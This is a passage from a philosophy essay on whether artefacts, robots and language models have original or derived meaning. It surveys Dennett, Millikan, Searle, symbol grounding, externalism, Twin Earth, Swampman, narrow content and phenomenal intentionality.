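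It isn't obvious exactly when Q changes its meaning. A counter showing that the device accepted well over a million coins before the move wouldn't settle the matter, because it doesn't record which country's coins they were. Dennett follows Millikan in thinking that the timing depends on whether someone chose the device for its new job. If the holder of a soft-drink franchise in Panama picked it because it would accept balboas, Q is already correct when the device accepts its first balboa. If the device arrived there by accident, Q means nothing about balboas until someone notices that the device is useful.

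Philosophers who believe in original meaning can accept all this, because they regard talk of the device's "mistakes" as a convenient metaphor. But they disagree with Dennett when he applies the same reasoning to people.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett asks us to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way to get there is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401, and the capsule will need power and protection for more than four hundred years. This person could install it somewhere that seems safe, but it couldn't move away if anyone decided to build a motorway there. So they put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move out of danger and look for energy.

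Since the owner will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete for fuel with other robots like it, or form alliances with them. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which might take a century to achieve and turn out to be unwise. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its owner. But if an artefact can have only derived meaning, nothing in the robot is about fuel or danger except in the sense its designers intended.

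Dennett then points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people similarly. On Dawkins's account, human bodies are survival machines that natural selection has designed to preserve genes. People can still have goals that conflict with preserving their genes, just as the robot can have goals that conflict with its owner's interests. If the robot's meaning is derived because something else designed it for a purpose, then so is ours. Dennett concludes that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. Each gets its meaning from its role in a larger system of purposes, and human purposes ultimately come from natural selection.

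### Can natural selection lend a meaning?

In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Kenneth Aizawa and Fred Adams distinguish four claims that Dennett seems to make: that humans lack original meaning, that they have only derived meaning, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original meaning does not exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The claims are also hard to combine. For example, if people have only derived meaning, then derived and original meaning must be distinct.

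The main problem is that natural selection has no meanings to pass on. French speakers can give a sentence its meaning because they already have thoughts about thirst, but genes have no thoughts about shopping to pass on to a list in someone's head. A woman's ability to digest milk also comes from natural selection, but she hasn't borrowed it from something else that digests milk. Jafarov accuses Dennett of confusing biological derivation, in which one thing evolves because of another, with semantic derivation, in which someone assigns a meaning or a task. Aizawa and Adams similarly observe that even if people are born with some representations, these aren't representations for the genes, because genes don't use them.

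Dennett asks how the literal meaning of human thoughts could depend on the purposes of genes, which have purposes only in an as-if sense. He answers that natural selection can favour a trait for a reason without representing that reason, and that the source of all meaning had to be something of this kind. This answer has some merit because it avoids a regress in which thoughts get their meaning from further thoughts.

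But then it is misleading to say that the products of selection have derived meaning "in just the same way" as books and maps. If derived meaning must come from another mind, and selection isn't a mind, then meaning that comes from selection is original. Millikan agrees with Dennett about where meaning comes from, so this part of their disagreement is largely about how to use the word "derived".

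Searle thinks a brain's present powers give its states their meaning. If Dennett and Millikan are right, the meaning depends instead on what the states are for, so it could change without any change inside the brain, as it did in the coin checker. A thinker would then have no special authority about what her own thoughts meant. Dennett also holds that when it is unclear what a part is for, there may be no further fact about what its states mean.

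Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, raises a different objection. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. He argues that calling a computer's meaning derived means saying that its programmer's work is enough to explain what its states are supposed to do. For human minds, natural selection would have to be enough to explain this.

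Nanay doubts that it is. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that is enough to explain why this corkscrew has the function of opening bottles. But natural selection acted on the hearts of a man's ancestors. It can explain the function of his own heart only if his heart belongs to the same type as theirs, and Nanay argues that there is no satisfactory way to define the type:

- If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular, because it already assumes the function.
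- If they are whatever has a certain shape, the type leaves out malformed hearts, and the hearts of many other species.
- If they are whatever comes from copies of the same genes, the same rule would put an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian in one type, since one evolved from the other. Excluding distant ancestors doesn't help, because what counts as too distant depends on whether selection has given the part a new function.

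If this argument works, it threatens Millikan's theory as well as Dennett's comparison, because her theory also needs a way to say which earlier parts belong to the same type as a present one. Someone who thinks that selection gives the frog's visual states their content therefore can't use Nanay's argument against Dennett without undermining their own view. A simpler objection to Dennett is that selection isn't a mind. Nanay points out that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think.

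### What the robot shows about design

The comparison between people and the robot is more convincing as an argument that the robot could have original meaning too. If an unthinking process of selection can produce original meaning in people, it isn't clear why involving engineers should prevent it in a robot.

Suppose a robot's engineers are long dead and its owner is unconscious. One of the robot's internal states usually occurs when there is fuel nearby, and steers the robot towards it. If the state occurs when there is no fuel nearby, the robot wastes power and may eventually stop. None of this requires anyone to interpret the state, whereas a printed sentence can't guide anything until someone reads it.

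A second robot could be exactly like the first, except that its design arose from accidental variations among simpler robots that copied themselves. On Millikan's theory, the second robot's state could have original meaning. It would be strange if the first robot's state lacked original meaning just because an engineer had foreseen that such a state would be useful.

When the first robot leaves the workshop, its state plausibly gets its function, and so its meaning, from the engineer's intention. It is less plausible that the meaning still comes from the engineer after three hundred years in which the robot has kept going because states of this kind led it to fuel. That history resembles the individual survival that can supply a function on Shea's theory. The coin checker has no such history. It stays in service because people like what it does, and its mistakes matter only to them.

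Meaning isn't always derived when minds are involved in selection. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs for herding, but a sheepdog that sees a sheep doesn't borrow the content of its perception from the shepherds.

### Machines that learn

Dretske thought that an artefact could acquire original meaning but couldn't start out with it. Any function its engineers built in would be an assigned one, but learning could give its states functions of their own. Dennett replied that if learning can do this during one animal's life, natural selection should be able to do it for innate states over many generations. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and this behaviour has a purpose even though the cuckoo presumably doesn't know it.

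Millikan's theory also gives functions to learned states. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends Millikan's idea that something produced by learning during an individual's life can have a "derived" function, meaning one that depends on another function. Calling a function derived doesn't imply that any mind has lent a meaning. In a machine, engineers supplied the learning mechanism's function, so everything the machine learns might seem to get its meaning from them.

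Engineers can give a machine a purpose without giving its internal states their particular content. Suppose they design a cleaning robot that maps whatever home it is in. After a week, one of its internal states corresponds to the gap behind a certain sofa in Leeds, and the robot uses this state to avoid getting stuck there. No engineer has thought about that gap, so the state can't have borrowed its content from an engineer's thought. The engineers chose the robot's task and a general method for mapping places, but the state got its particular content from the robot's contact with the room.

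Someone can also assign a meaning to the same state. Suppose the robot's owner labels one region of its map "nursery". If the baby later moves to another bedroom, the label becomes wrong, but the map is as accurate as before. If someone moves the sofa, the map becomes wrong, whatever the owner calls the rooms. In this case we can distinguish the assigned meaning from the robot's own by looking at what would make each one wrong.

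It is harder to tell whether a machine's meaning is borrowed when people also supply the feedback it learns from. If a network learns from photographs that people have labelled as cats or not, what its states represent depends partly on those people. If they had labelled foxes as cats, the network would have learned something different. But a child also depends on her parents' corrections when she learns the word "cat", and we don't conclude that the meaning of her thoughts about cats is borrowed from them.

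A better reason to call the network's meaning derived is that the network uses its "cat" state only to produce a label for people to read. In this respect it resembles the automated encyclopedia. The child can also use her thought to find the cat or avoid being scratched. If the network were part of a robot that had to keep cats away from its own wiring, its "cat" state would have a use that didn't depend on anyone reading a label, so there would be less reason to say that its meaning came from the people who labelled the photographs.

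## What could give a language model's internal states their meaning?

A language model that only reads and writes text is much like the automated encyclopedia in the previous section. People wrote the text it learned from, and people read the text it produces. It has never seen Paris or anything else, so it is natural to think that when it writes about Paris, all the meaning comes from its readers.

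In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in older AI systems, which manipulated them according to rules, could have a meaning of their own instead of inheriting one from the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knew no Hungarian and had only a Hungarian dictionary would face a similar problem, because looking up the words in a definition would lead her only to more Hungarian. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that the same problem arises for language models, which work with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols.

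Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never come across a coconut, so it seems unable to mean coconuts when it sends the signals for "coconut". Bender and Koller also expected it to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose instead that the islanders might never notice the switch. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

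Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations, such as a stored image of a horse. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one representation with another, and doesn't explain how the image came to be about horses. They argue that a solution must explain "referential grounding", their term for whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that this needs explaining but doesn't agree that they have explained it.

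### Words and states

Whether a model's words mean anything is a different question from whether its internal states represent facts. A photocopy of a novel is full of meaningful sentences, but nothing inside the photocopier represents the plot. Goldstein and Levinstein give a converse example, in which someone who knows no French recites French sentences by their sound. She has beliefs and desires, but it isn't clear that her French words mean anything when she says them.

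To compare the answers, imagine a text-only model with an internal state, P, that connects Paris with France. If researchers edit P so that it connects Paris with Italy, the model writes that Paris is in Italy and advises visitors to learn Italian. (The edits to the Othello board and to the Texas features had similar effects.) So P carries information, and the model uses it. But P might represent that Paris is in France, or only that "France" is a likely word in this context, or nothing at all.

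### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a model's words may refer to things the model has had no contact with. Suppose some ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student who has just read this claim in a short, inaccurate article, texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

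Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but when he says "Peano" he still refers to Peano, because he picked up the name from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points to an elm and calls it a beech. On this view, which philosophers call externalism, a speaker can refer to something without having encountered it, knowing much about it or being able to recognise it.

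If a model learns "Peano" from the article that Luke read, the word has the same history as it does for Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that models can't refer because they only receive the shapes of words. The words in a model's training texts have histories that connect them with things, whether or not the model can discover those histories. Whether a model belongs to the community of speakers remains uncertain. It converses much as a member would, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument that it is one.

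If they are right, the word "Paris" in the model's output refers to the city. But we can't infer from this what P represents, or whether it represents anything, because a photocopied "Paris" also refers to the city.

### Intending to say something

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that people can refer to things they know nothing about, but argue that doing so requires an intention. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees that it is a cricket bat and thinks she means that. She has still said something false, so what she said must depend on what she intended.

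Borrowing a name also requires an intention. Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's words mean nothing, because it has no such intentions. In their view, when a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and choose the most useful interpretation. They call the result "ersatz meaning".

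The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require needn't be conscious or elaborate. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and it is enough that her thought about the animal leads her to speak. A model could presumably do something similar if it had different internal states for the two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such states, partly because, they say, a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. This is true of the vector a word starts with, but later layers change that vector to reflect the words before it. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

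They also point out that the same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and that its vectors don't indicate which kind of data they encode. But nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are also much alike, and nobody concludes from this that nerve impulses can't represent anything.

A third argument starts from an imagined case in which English words have the same grammar and statistics but very different meanings. A model would have learned the same weights, so its outputs seem insensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept that the weights would be the same, because she thinks two speakers can match internally while their words refer to different things. It is also hard to see how the statistics could stay the same. If "Paris" had been the name of a soup, people wouldn't have written it so often near "Seine".

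So the dispute over whether a model's words refer depends partly on whether its internal states are about anything. If P is about Paris and leads the model to write "Paris", the model comes close to having the kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye think reference requires. If P isn't about anything, the model lacks that intention, and its words can refer only if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that reference requires less.

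Perhaps the history of the training texts gives P its content directly. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system can denote the main causal source of a set of information it received in training. The main source of the information behind P is presumably the city of Paris, so P would be about Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer were the main source of the model's vector for the name, the model would refer to him even when giving another Muhammad his credit score. They add that not every effect represents its cause, which was also the problem with treating tree rings as representations.

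### What training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a causal connection is not enough to give a state meaning, so they turn to teleosemantics. Like Dretske, they hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so.

They think text-only models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world write the text. The information is second-hand, but so is most of what anyone knows about quarks or ancient cities. But Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that people often write about absent, future and fictional things, so the word "coconut" in a message is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. This difficulty matters less for P, because Paris is in France wherever the writer is.

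For the second condition, they turn to how developers train a chatbot. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a huge number of texts, and a procedure adjusts its weights to make the right token more probable. Developers then train it on instructions with good responses, and on pairs of responses that people have ranked. If these people always choose the more accurate response, training strengthens states like P because they lead to true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world and not just on other text. The developers wanted accurate answers, but none of them had to plan P or even know about it.

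Schüle doubts that this later training matters so much, because it mainly controls a model's output without greatly altering its internal representations. Earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities before developers began training them this way. If P already existed, the later training didn't create it but may have preserved it, and a part can owe its function to whatever preserved it. For P to get its function this way, the training must have kept P because P led to accurate answers, not merely left it unchanged.

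Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone might be enough to give a model's internal states meaning. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is the Othello model, which learned to track the board although it was trained only to predict moves. They expect this to happen only in some domains, since most text doesn't follow strict rules. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello's rules are rather like a grammar, because they determine which sequences of moves are allowed. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a model's grasp of physical events.

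### Predicting text, pleasing raters or tracking the world

Even if training gave P a function, we still need to know what the function is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people are likely to write.

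We can do the same with Paris. Suppose that it secretly became independent last night:

| What training selected P for | What P represents | Is P wrong this morning? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | "France" is the likely word | No |
| Pleasing raters | Raters will accept "France" | No |
| Tracking the world | Paris is in France | Yes |

Williams thinks the answer depends on how the model was trained. Pre-training scores the model only on how well it predicts the next token, so predicting a common falsehood counts as a success when the text contains it. A model with no further training therefore has the overall task of predicting text. If the model is also trained on people's ratings of its answers for honesty or helpfulness, that training selects against false answers because they are false, so tracking the truth can become part of its task.

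However, a system's overall task doesn't determine what each of its states represents. A frog's visual system can have the function of tracking small dark things even though what the frog needs is food. Williams allows that a model might track the world as a means of predicting text. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out a country's real capital and then replace it with a plausible mistake.

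The possibility that P tracks raters' approval is harder to rule out. Raters compare answers with what they believe or can look up, not directly with the world. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour the state that produced "Sydney". Raters approve of "France" because they believe that Paris is in France, and they believe this because it is true. The approval, the belief and the fact all help to explain why training kept P, just as a speck, an insect and a meal all help to explain why frogs snap.

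A text-only model can't check what it learns by looking at things for itself, as a child who learns words from her parents' corrections can. So it seems to me undecided whether P's function is to track France's borders or what informed people believe about them. The two would differ only when informed people were wrong.

In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model with images as input may still represent only patterns of pixels, and that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't automatically give its states new contents. That depends on whether training selected the states for guiding successful behaviour. This is more plausible for recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of the robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states might have "alien" contents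 that don't match human concepts. P might then represent a relation between Paris and France that is useful for prediction but that people have no word for.

### Maps made from text

A model's states might also get their meaning from how they relate to one another. Williams describes several cases in which these relations match something outside the model. In one early language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities between activations for colour words, such as "violet" and "turquoise", partly matched the similarities between the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in models' activations that corresponded to the locations of places and the dates of events.

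Such matches are so easy to find that they aren't enough for representation. Language models call for extra caution because people write about similar colours in similar ways, so the statistics of colour words partly match the colours themselves. A model that used only these statistics would match the colours too, as a side effect.

Williams therefore asks, as Shea does, whether the model's processing responds to the relations among its states and whether the match between those relations and the world helps the model at its task. Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence on the first question. They found that models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a certain vector to their activations. When the researchers took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". But it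 often made the right city more probable without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

To answer the second question, Williams proposes an experiment. Text probably links Australia more closely with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more closely with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to better match either the real capitals or these verbal associations, and see which change improved its performance more. Performance would be measured by how accurately the model predicts text if it had only pre-training, or by how accurately it answers questions if later training rewarded truth.

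In a similar test, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two models' activations, then moved the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at identifying a city's country, while moving them closer helped a little. We would want this sort of evidence about P. But Williams points out that they didn't compare the map with verbal associations, and that they marked answers by whether they were true, although neither model's training rewarded truth. On this view, P represents Paris as being in France if the match with real geography is what helps the model, but represents only patterns of words if the match with those patterns explains the model's success better.

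### Does it matter that models agree?

If many different models developed the same internal structure, that might suggest that they had all learned the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. To compare two models, they calculated how similar each pair of inputs was according to each model's activations, then checked whether the two sets of similarities agreed. The agreement was stronger between larger and more capable models, even when one handled images and the other handled text.

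Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that agreement between models doesn't settle what any state represents. Two models might both place Paris closer to Lyon than to Tokyo because of where the cities are, or because of how people write about them. This is a version of the disjunction problem, and finding more models that agree doesn't solve it. They recommend studying what particular states do when a model performs a particular task.

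The agreement may also be weaker than it seemed. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger's group controlled for this, many of the signs of agreement disappeared, though some more local similarities remained. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models shared a state like P, not whether that state was about a city or a word.

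### Meaning without reference

All of these proposals try to connect P with something outside the model. Conceptual role semantics instead holds that the meaning of a word or state depends on its role in reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this idea in 2022 to argue that language models can capture meaning. The approach works best for logical words. Someone means "and" by a word if she is willing to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". This doesn't require contact with any object.

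Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND gate has a high output voltage if and only if both its inputs are high, but nothing in the gate means "and". They think the pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express something that can be true or false.

On this approach, P would have a meaning if it played the right part in the model's inferences. The model might, for instance, combine P with other information to infer that Paris is in Europe or that the Louvre is in France. How well models do this has to be tested. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model handles "A is B" but fails with "B is A". If a model could identify the country Paris is in but couldn't identify a city in France, P would play a fairly limited part in its inferences.

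But even a rich role in inference leaves open what P is about. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there would make the same inferences with the word "water" as people on Earth did before they knew any chemistry. Putnam held that the word would still refer to a different liquid there, and Mandelkern and Linzen agree. If so, a role in inference doesn't determine which city has to be in which country for P to be correct, and P might have a meaning in some sense without representing a fact.

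### Meeting every theory's conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid having to choose a theory. They take five conditions from the leading ones and argue that language models meet them all. The internal states must:

1. carry information about the world;
2. affect what the system does;
3. take part in reasoning that makes sense;
4. match the structure of what they represent; and
5. result from some process of selection.

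One of their examples for the third condition is a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face. It first memorised the answers in its training data, then developed a general method and discarded what it had memorised. For the fifth condition, they compare training with natural selection. Mutations are random, unlike adjustments to a network's weights, but in their view this difference doesn't affect whether the results have functions.

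The survey makes it hard to dismiss the whole idea of representation in language models, but it is less helpful about any particular state, because much of the evidence comes from different models and tasks. For example, the evidence about structure includes colours and directions in GPT-3, while much of the evidence about effects comes from the Othello model. To show that P represents Paris as being in France, we would need evidence that P itself meets the conditions and that each condition involves that same fact. If P carries information about a city but training selected it for predicting a word, these conditions suggest different contents for P.

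Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is more sceptical about the theories themselves. Wu distinguishes a statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data, from a state that a system uses in a way that depends on what the state is about. Complexity alone doesn't turn an encoding into such a state. Wu argues that the main theories of mind, including teleosemantics, can't explain how a system first comes to have these states, because each relies at some point on the system already being organised to represent things. If so, we can't use these theories to show that P is more than a statistical encoding.

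One of Wu's examples is Dretske's account of learning, which requires an animal with the right causal organisation, but this requirement doesn't seem circular. Before training, Dretske's rat needed a state that indicated the light and a brain that could strengthen connections, but the state didn't yet have to represent anything. A language model likewise starts with a rule for adjusting its weights, and the rule works whether or not any of the model's states represent anything yet.

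Wu also requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. This requirement is harder for a text-only model to meet. During training, a wrong answer changes the weights, but if Paris left France after training ended, P could go on producing "France" without anything in the model registering a mistake. A frog that swallows a pellet may not register a mistake either, so on a strict reading this requirement would exclude the frog's visual states as well as P.

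## Can meaning be settled by what is inside a system alone?

If Paris stopped being part of France tonight, a language model's state could become false without anything inside the model changing, because truth depends on the world as well as on meaning. It is harder to say whether the meaning itself could change while everything inside stayed the same. The meaning of a state in Dennett's coin checker seemed to change in this way, from quarters in America to quarter-balboas in Panama, but that meaning was derived. Some original meaning might instead be fixed internally, so that any two systems alike in every inner respect must share it. This question is separate from Searle's, which was whether a meaning comes from another mind.

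### Oscar and his twin

The best-known argument against internally fixed meaning is Putnam's Twin Earth example, from 1975. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, it is around 1750, before anyone has discovered the chemical structure of water. Oscar lives on Earth, and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its lakes contain XYZ instead of H₂O. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" already referred to H₂O, because Oscar used it for the kind of stuff around him, whatever its hidden nature turned out to be. Twin Oscar has never come across H₂O, so his word refers to XYZ. Other philosophers extended the argument from words to thoughts, holding that when Oscar thinks that water is wet, his twin has a thought about something else.

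Human bodies are mostly water, so Twin Oscar couldn't be an exact duplicate. But Putnam had other examples without this flaw, such as a planet on which aluminium and molybdenum are swapped.

In 1979 Tyler Burge argued that what a person believes can also depend on how other people use words. In his example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. Suppose he had been exactly the same inside but had lived among people who used "arthritis" for rheumatic ailments in general. Burge thought the man would then have had a different belief, one that could be true.

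Gabriel Segal, who thinks internal factors determine all mental content, replies that people have reasoned with and acted on their concepts of witches and phlogiston, although neither exists. So perhaps the concept of water doesn't depend on the environment either. He also doubts that someone who thinks the thigh can have arthritis has the ordinary concept of arthritis. The witch example shows that a concept can guide behaviour without referring to anything, but not that internal factors determine what a concept refers to when it does refer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes externalism as the more popular position.

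### A man with no past

Theories based on selected functions also allow internally identical systems to differ in meaning, as with the rats from Edinburgh and London. But these theories make history essential, and an example that Donald Davidson introduced in 1987 makes that hard to accept. Some particles collide by accident and form a perfect replica of Davidson, called Swampman. He wasn't copied from Davidson, has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Davidson's friends can't tell the difference, even in conversation. But if functions come only from a history of selection, Swampman's eyes aren't for seeing and none of his brain states represents anything.

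Millikan and Neander accept this conclusion. Neander argues that people assume Swampman's eyes have a function because everything so intricate in nature is a product of selection, and that this habit misleads them when they imagine an accidental creature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both philosophers compare the case with water. There couldn't be water without H₂O, though in 1700 it was easy to suppose there could. Having a thought might similarly have a hidden, historical nature. Being someone's daughter also depends on history, since a chance duplicate of a woman's daughter wouldn't be her daughter.

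This reply is consistent, but it creates a problem for anyone who values representations because they explain behaviour. Swampman would step back from an approaching cab as reliably as Davidson, and the same nerve impulses would move his legs, but by this account only Davidson would step back because he represented a cab.

Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says that his theory is only about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that philosophers can't claim to have explained what content consists in if they admit that something could have content without meeting their theory's conditions.

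Others drop the requirement of a history. Nanay proposes, roughly, that a part has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have a function from the start. Critics have attacked this account, but even if it is right, meaning still doesn't depend only on what is inside Swampman. Whether a response would help him survive depends on where he is. An inner state that steers him towards sweet things would be useful in an orchard and fatal in a place where everything sweet is poisonous.

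A less drastic option is to let functions arise during Swampman's own life. For Shea, functions can come from outcomes that have helped an individual survive, and for Dretske learning is enough. On either view, Swampman would begin with no contents and acquire them as his inner states helped him find food, avoid cabs or earn rewards. This has an odd consequence, though perhaps no odder than the example itself. He would say "good morning" on his first day without meaning anything by it, and there might be no exact moment when that changed.

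Swampman's experience is the hardest part of the case to explain away. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, a ripe tomato looks red to him as soon as he exists. But if the tomato looks red to him, it seems a certain way to him, which sounds like content. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, while Neander and Papineau deny that being conscious is enough for having content.

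### Narrow content

Many philosophers who accept Putnam's argument still think the twins' thoughts have something in common. They propose that a thought can have two kinds of content. Its broad content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Its narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker, so any exact duplicate of the thinker shares it.

One reason is that the twins behave alike. Fodor argued in 1987 that whatever explains their behaviour must be the same in both. He thought it didn't matter that only one of them gets H₂O when he reaches for a glass, because a fair comparison puts both twins in the same place. Similarly, an astronaut who can lift a hundred kilograms on the Moon isn't stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. Burge replied that we often identify what a thing can do by reference to its normal surroundings. For example, a heart differs from an organ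 for pumping waste, even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. Fodor later gave up the idea that narrow content matters to psychology.

Kripke's example of Pierre provides another reason to posit narrow content. Pierre grows up in France with a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English there without translating, and forms a belief he expresses as "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. His beliefs contradict each other if we go by broad content, but he hasn't reasoned badly. A difference in narrow content would explain how he can hold both beliefs without a mistake in reasoning.

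Narrow content is hard to specify. It might be a description, such as "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here", but the meanings of words like "liquid" and "lake" may also depend on the environment. Fodor treated narrow content as a rule that determines a thought's broad content from the thinker's surroundings. For Oscar's "water" thoughts, the rule gives thoughts about H₂O on Earth and about XYZ on Twin Earth. But such a rule isn't true or false. Suppose that Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and both twins think "Lake Superior is full of water". Twin Oscar's thought is true and Oscar's is false, although the rule is the same for both.

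A refinement gives narrow content a truth condition of its own. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks "that beaker contains water". For each way his situation might be, we can ask whether his thought would be true in that same situation:

| What filled the lakes where Oscar acquired the thought | What is in the beaker | Is his thought true? |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | Yes |
| H₂O | Sulphuric acid | No |
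| XYZ | XYZ | Yes |

The pattern of answers amounts to a condition that both twins share, namely that the liquid in the beaker is the same as the liquid that filled the lakes. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker object that this method needs a way to pick out the same thought in different situations. If we hold only the brain pattern constant, we have to include situations in which that pattern means that dogs have fur. If we hold the thought's narrow content constant, we assume what we were trying to find. David Chalmers's related theory doesn't require the thought to exist in each situation. He asks which complete descriptions of the world, if they turned out to be correct, would make the thought true.

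Even then, narrow content by itself doesn't determine whether a thought is true of the world. Suppose that Varnsen is in room 250 and his exact duplicate is in room 251 of the same building. Each thinks "I am in room 250", and only Varnsen is right. So whether the thought is true also depends on who is thinking it and, in other cases, when. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne, who devised the example, argue that defenders of narrow content need further specifications that no sensible notion of content should include. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, report them as concluding that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless". The need to specify who is thinking doesn't seem pointless, since anyone who understands the word "I" has to allow for it. But it does mean that a narrow content picks out a particular fact only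 in combination with something outside it.

### Starting from experience

Other philosophers think that what a state represents, at the most basic level, depends on what it is like to be in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines the view as the claim that conscious experience gives some states their content, and that all other content derives at least partly from the content of those states.

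Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that experience presents things as being a certain way, without first needing to be interpreted. Someone who sees a red pen on a table, with a chair behind it, experiences the red as belonging to the pen and the chair as further away. They then imagined two creatures whose experiences are the same throughout their lives. Because of what these experiences present, the creatures share many perceptual contents. They also share the feeling of accepting or rejecting what they seem to see, so they have the same perceptual beliefs. These in turn give them many of the same beliefs about other things.

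The view's supporters also appeal to a brain in a vat. In the example, a woman is lying on a beach while an exact duplicate of her brain floats in a tank, where a computer gives it the same stimulation. It seems that the duplicate would also believe, falsely, that it was on a beach. If so, the content of its belief doesn't depend on its ever having encountered a beach. Robert Wilson objects that this intuition already assumes the theory, so opponents have no reason to share it. A teleological theorist, for example, would first want to know the brain's history.

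If the view is right, it could settle some disputes about content that information and selected functions leave open. Nothing in someone's behaviour or surroundings seems to determine whether she is thinking about rabbits or about "undetached rabbit parts", a problem much like Egan's cows and cow stages. Supporters say that the two thoughts feel different. But this requires even abstract thoughts to have a distinctive feel, and people who introspect disagree about whether they do. Wilson reports that he had images of a speech on CNN when he thought that George Bush was President, but noticed nothing in particular when he had the same thought again after a short break.

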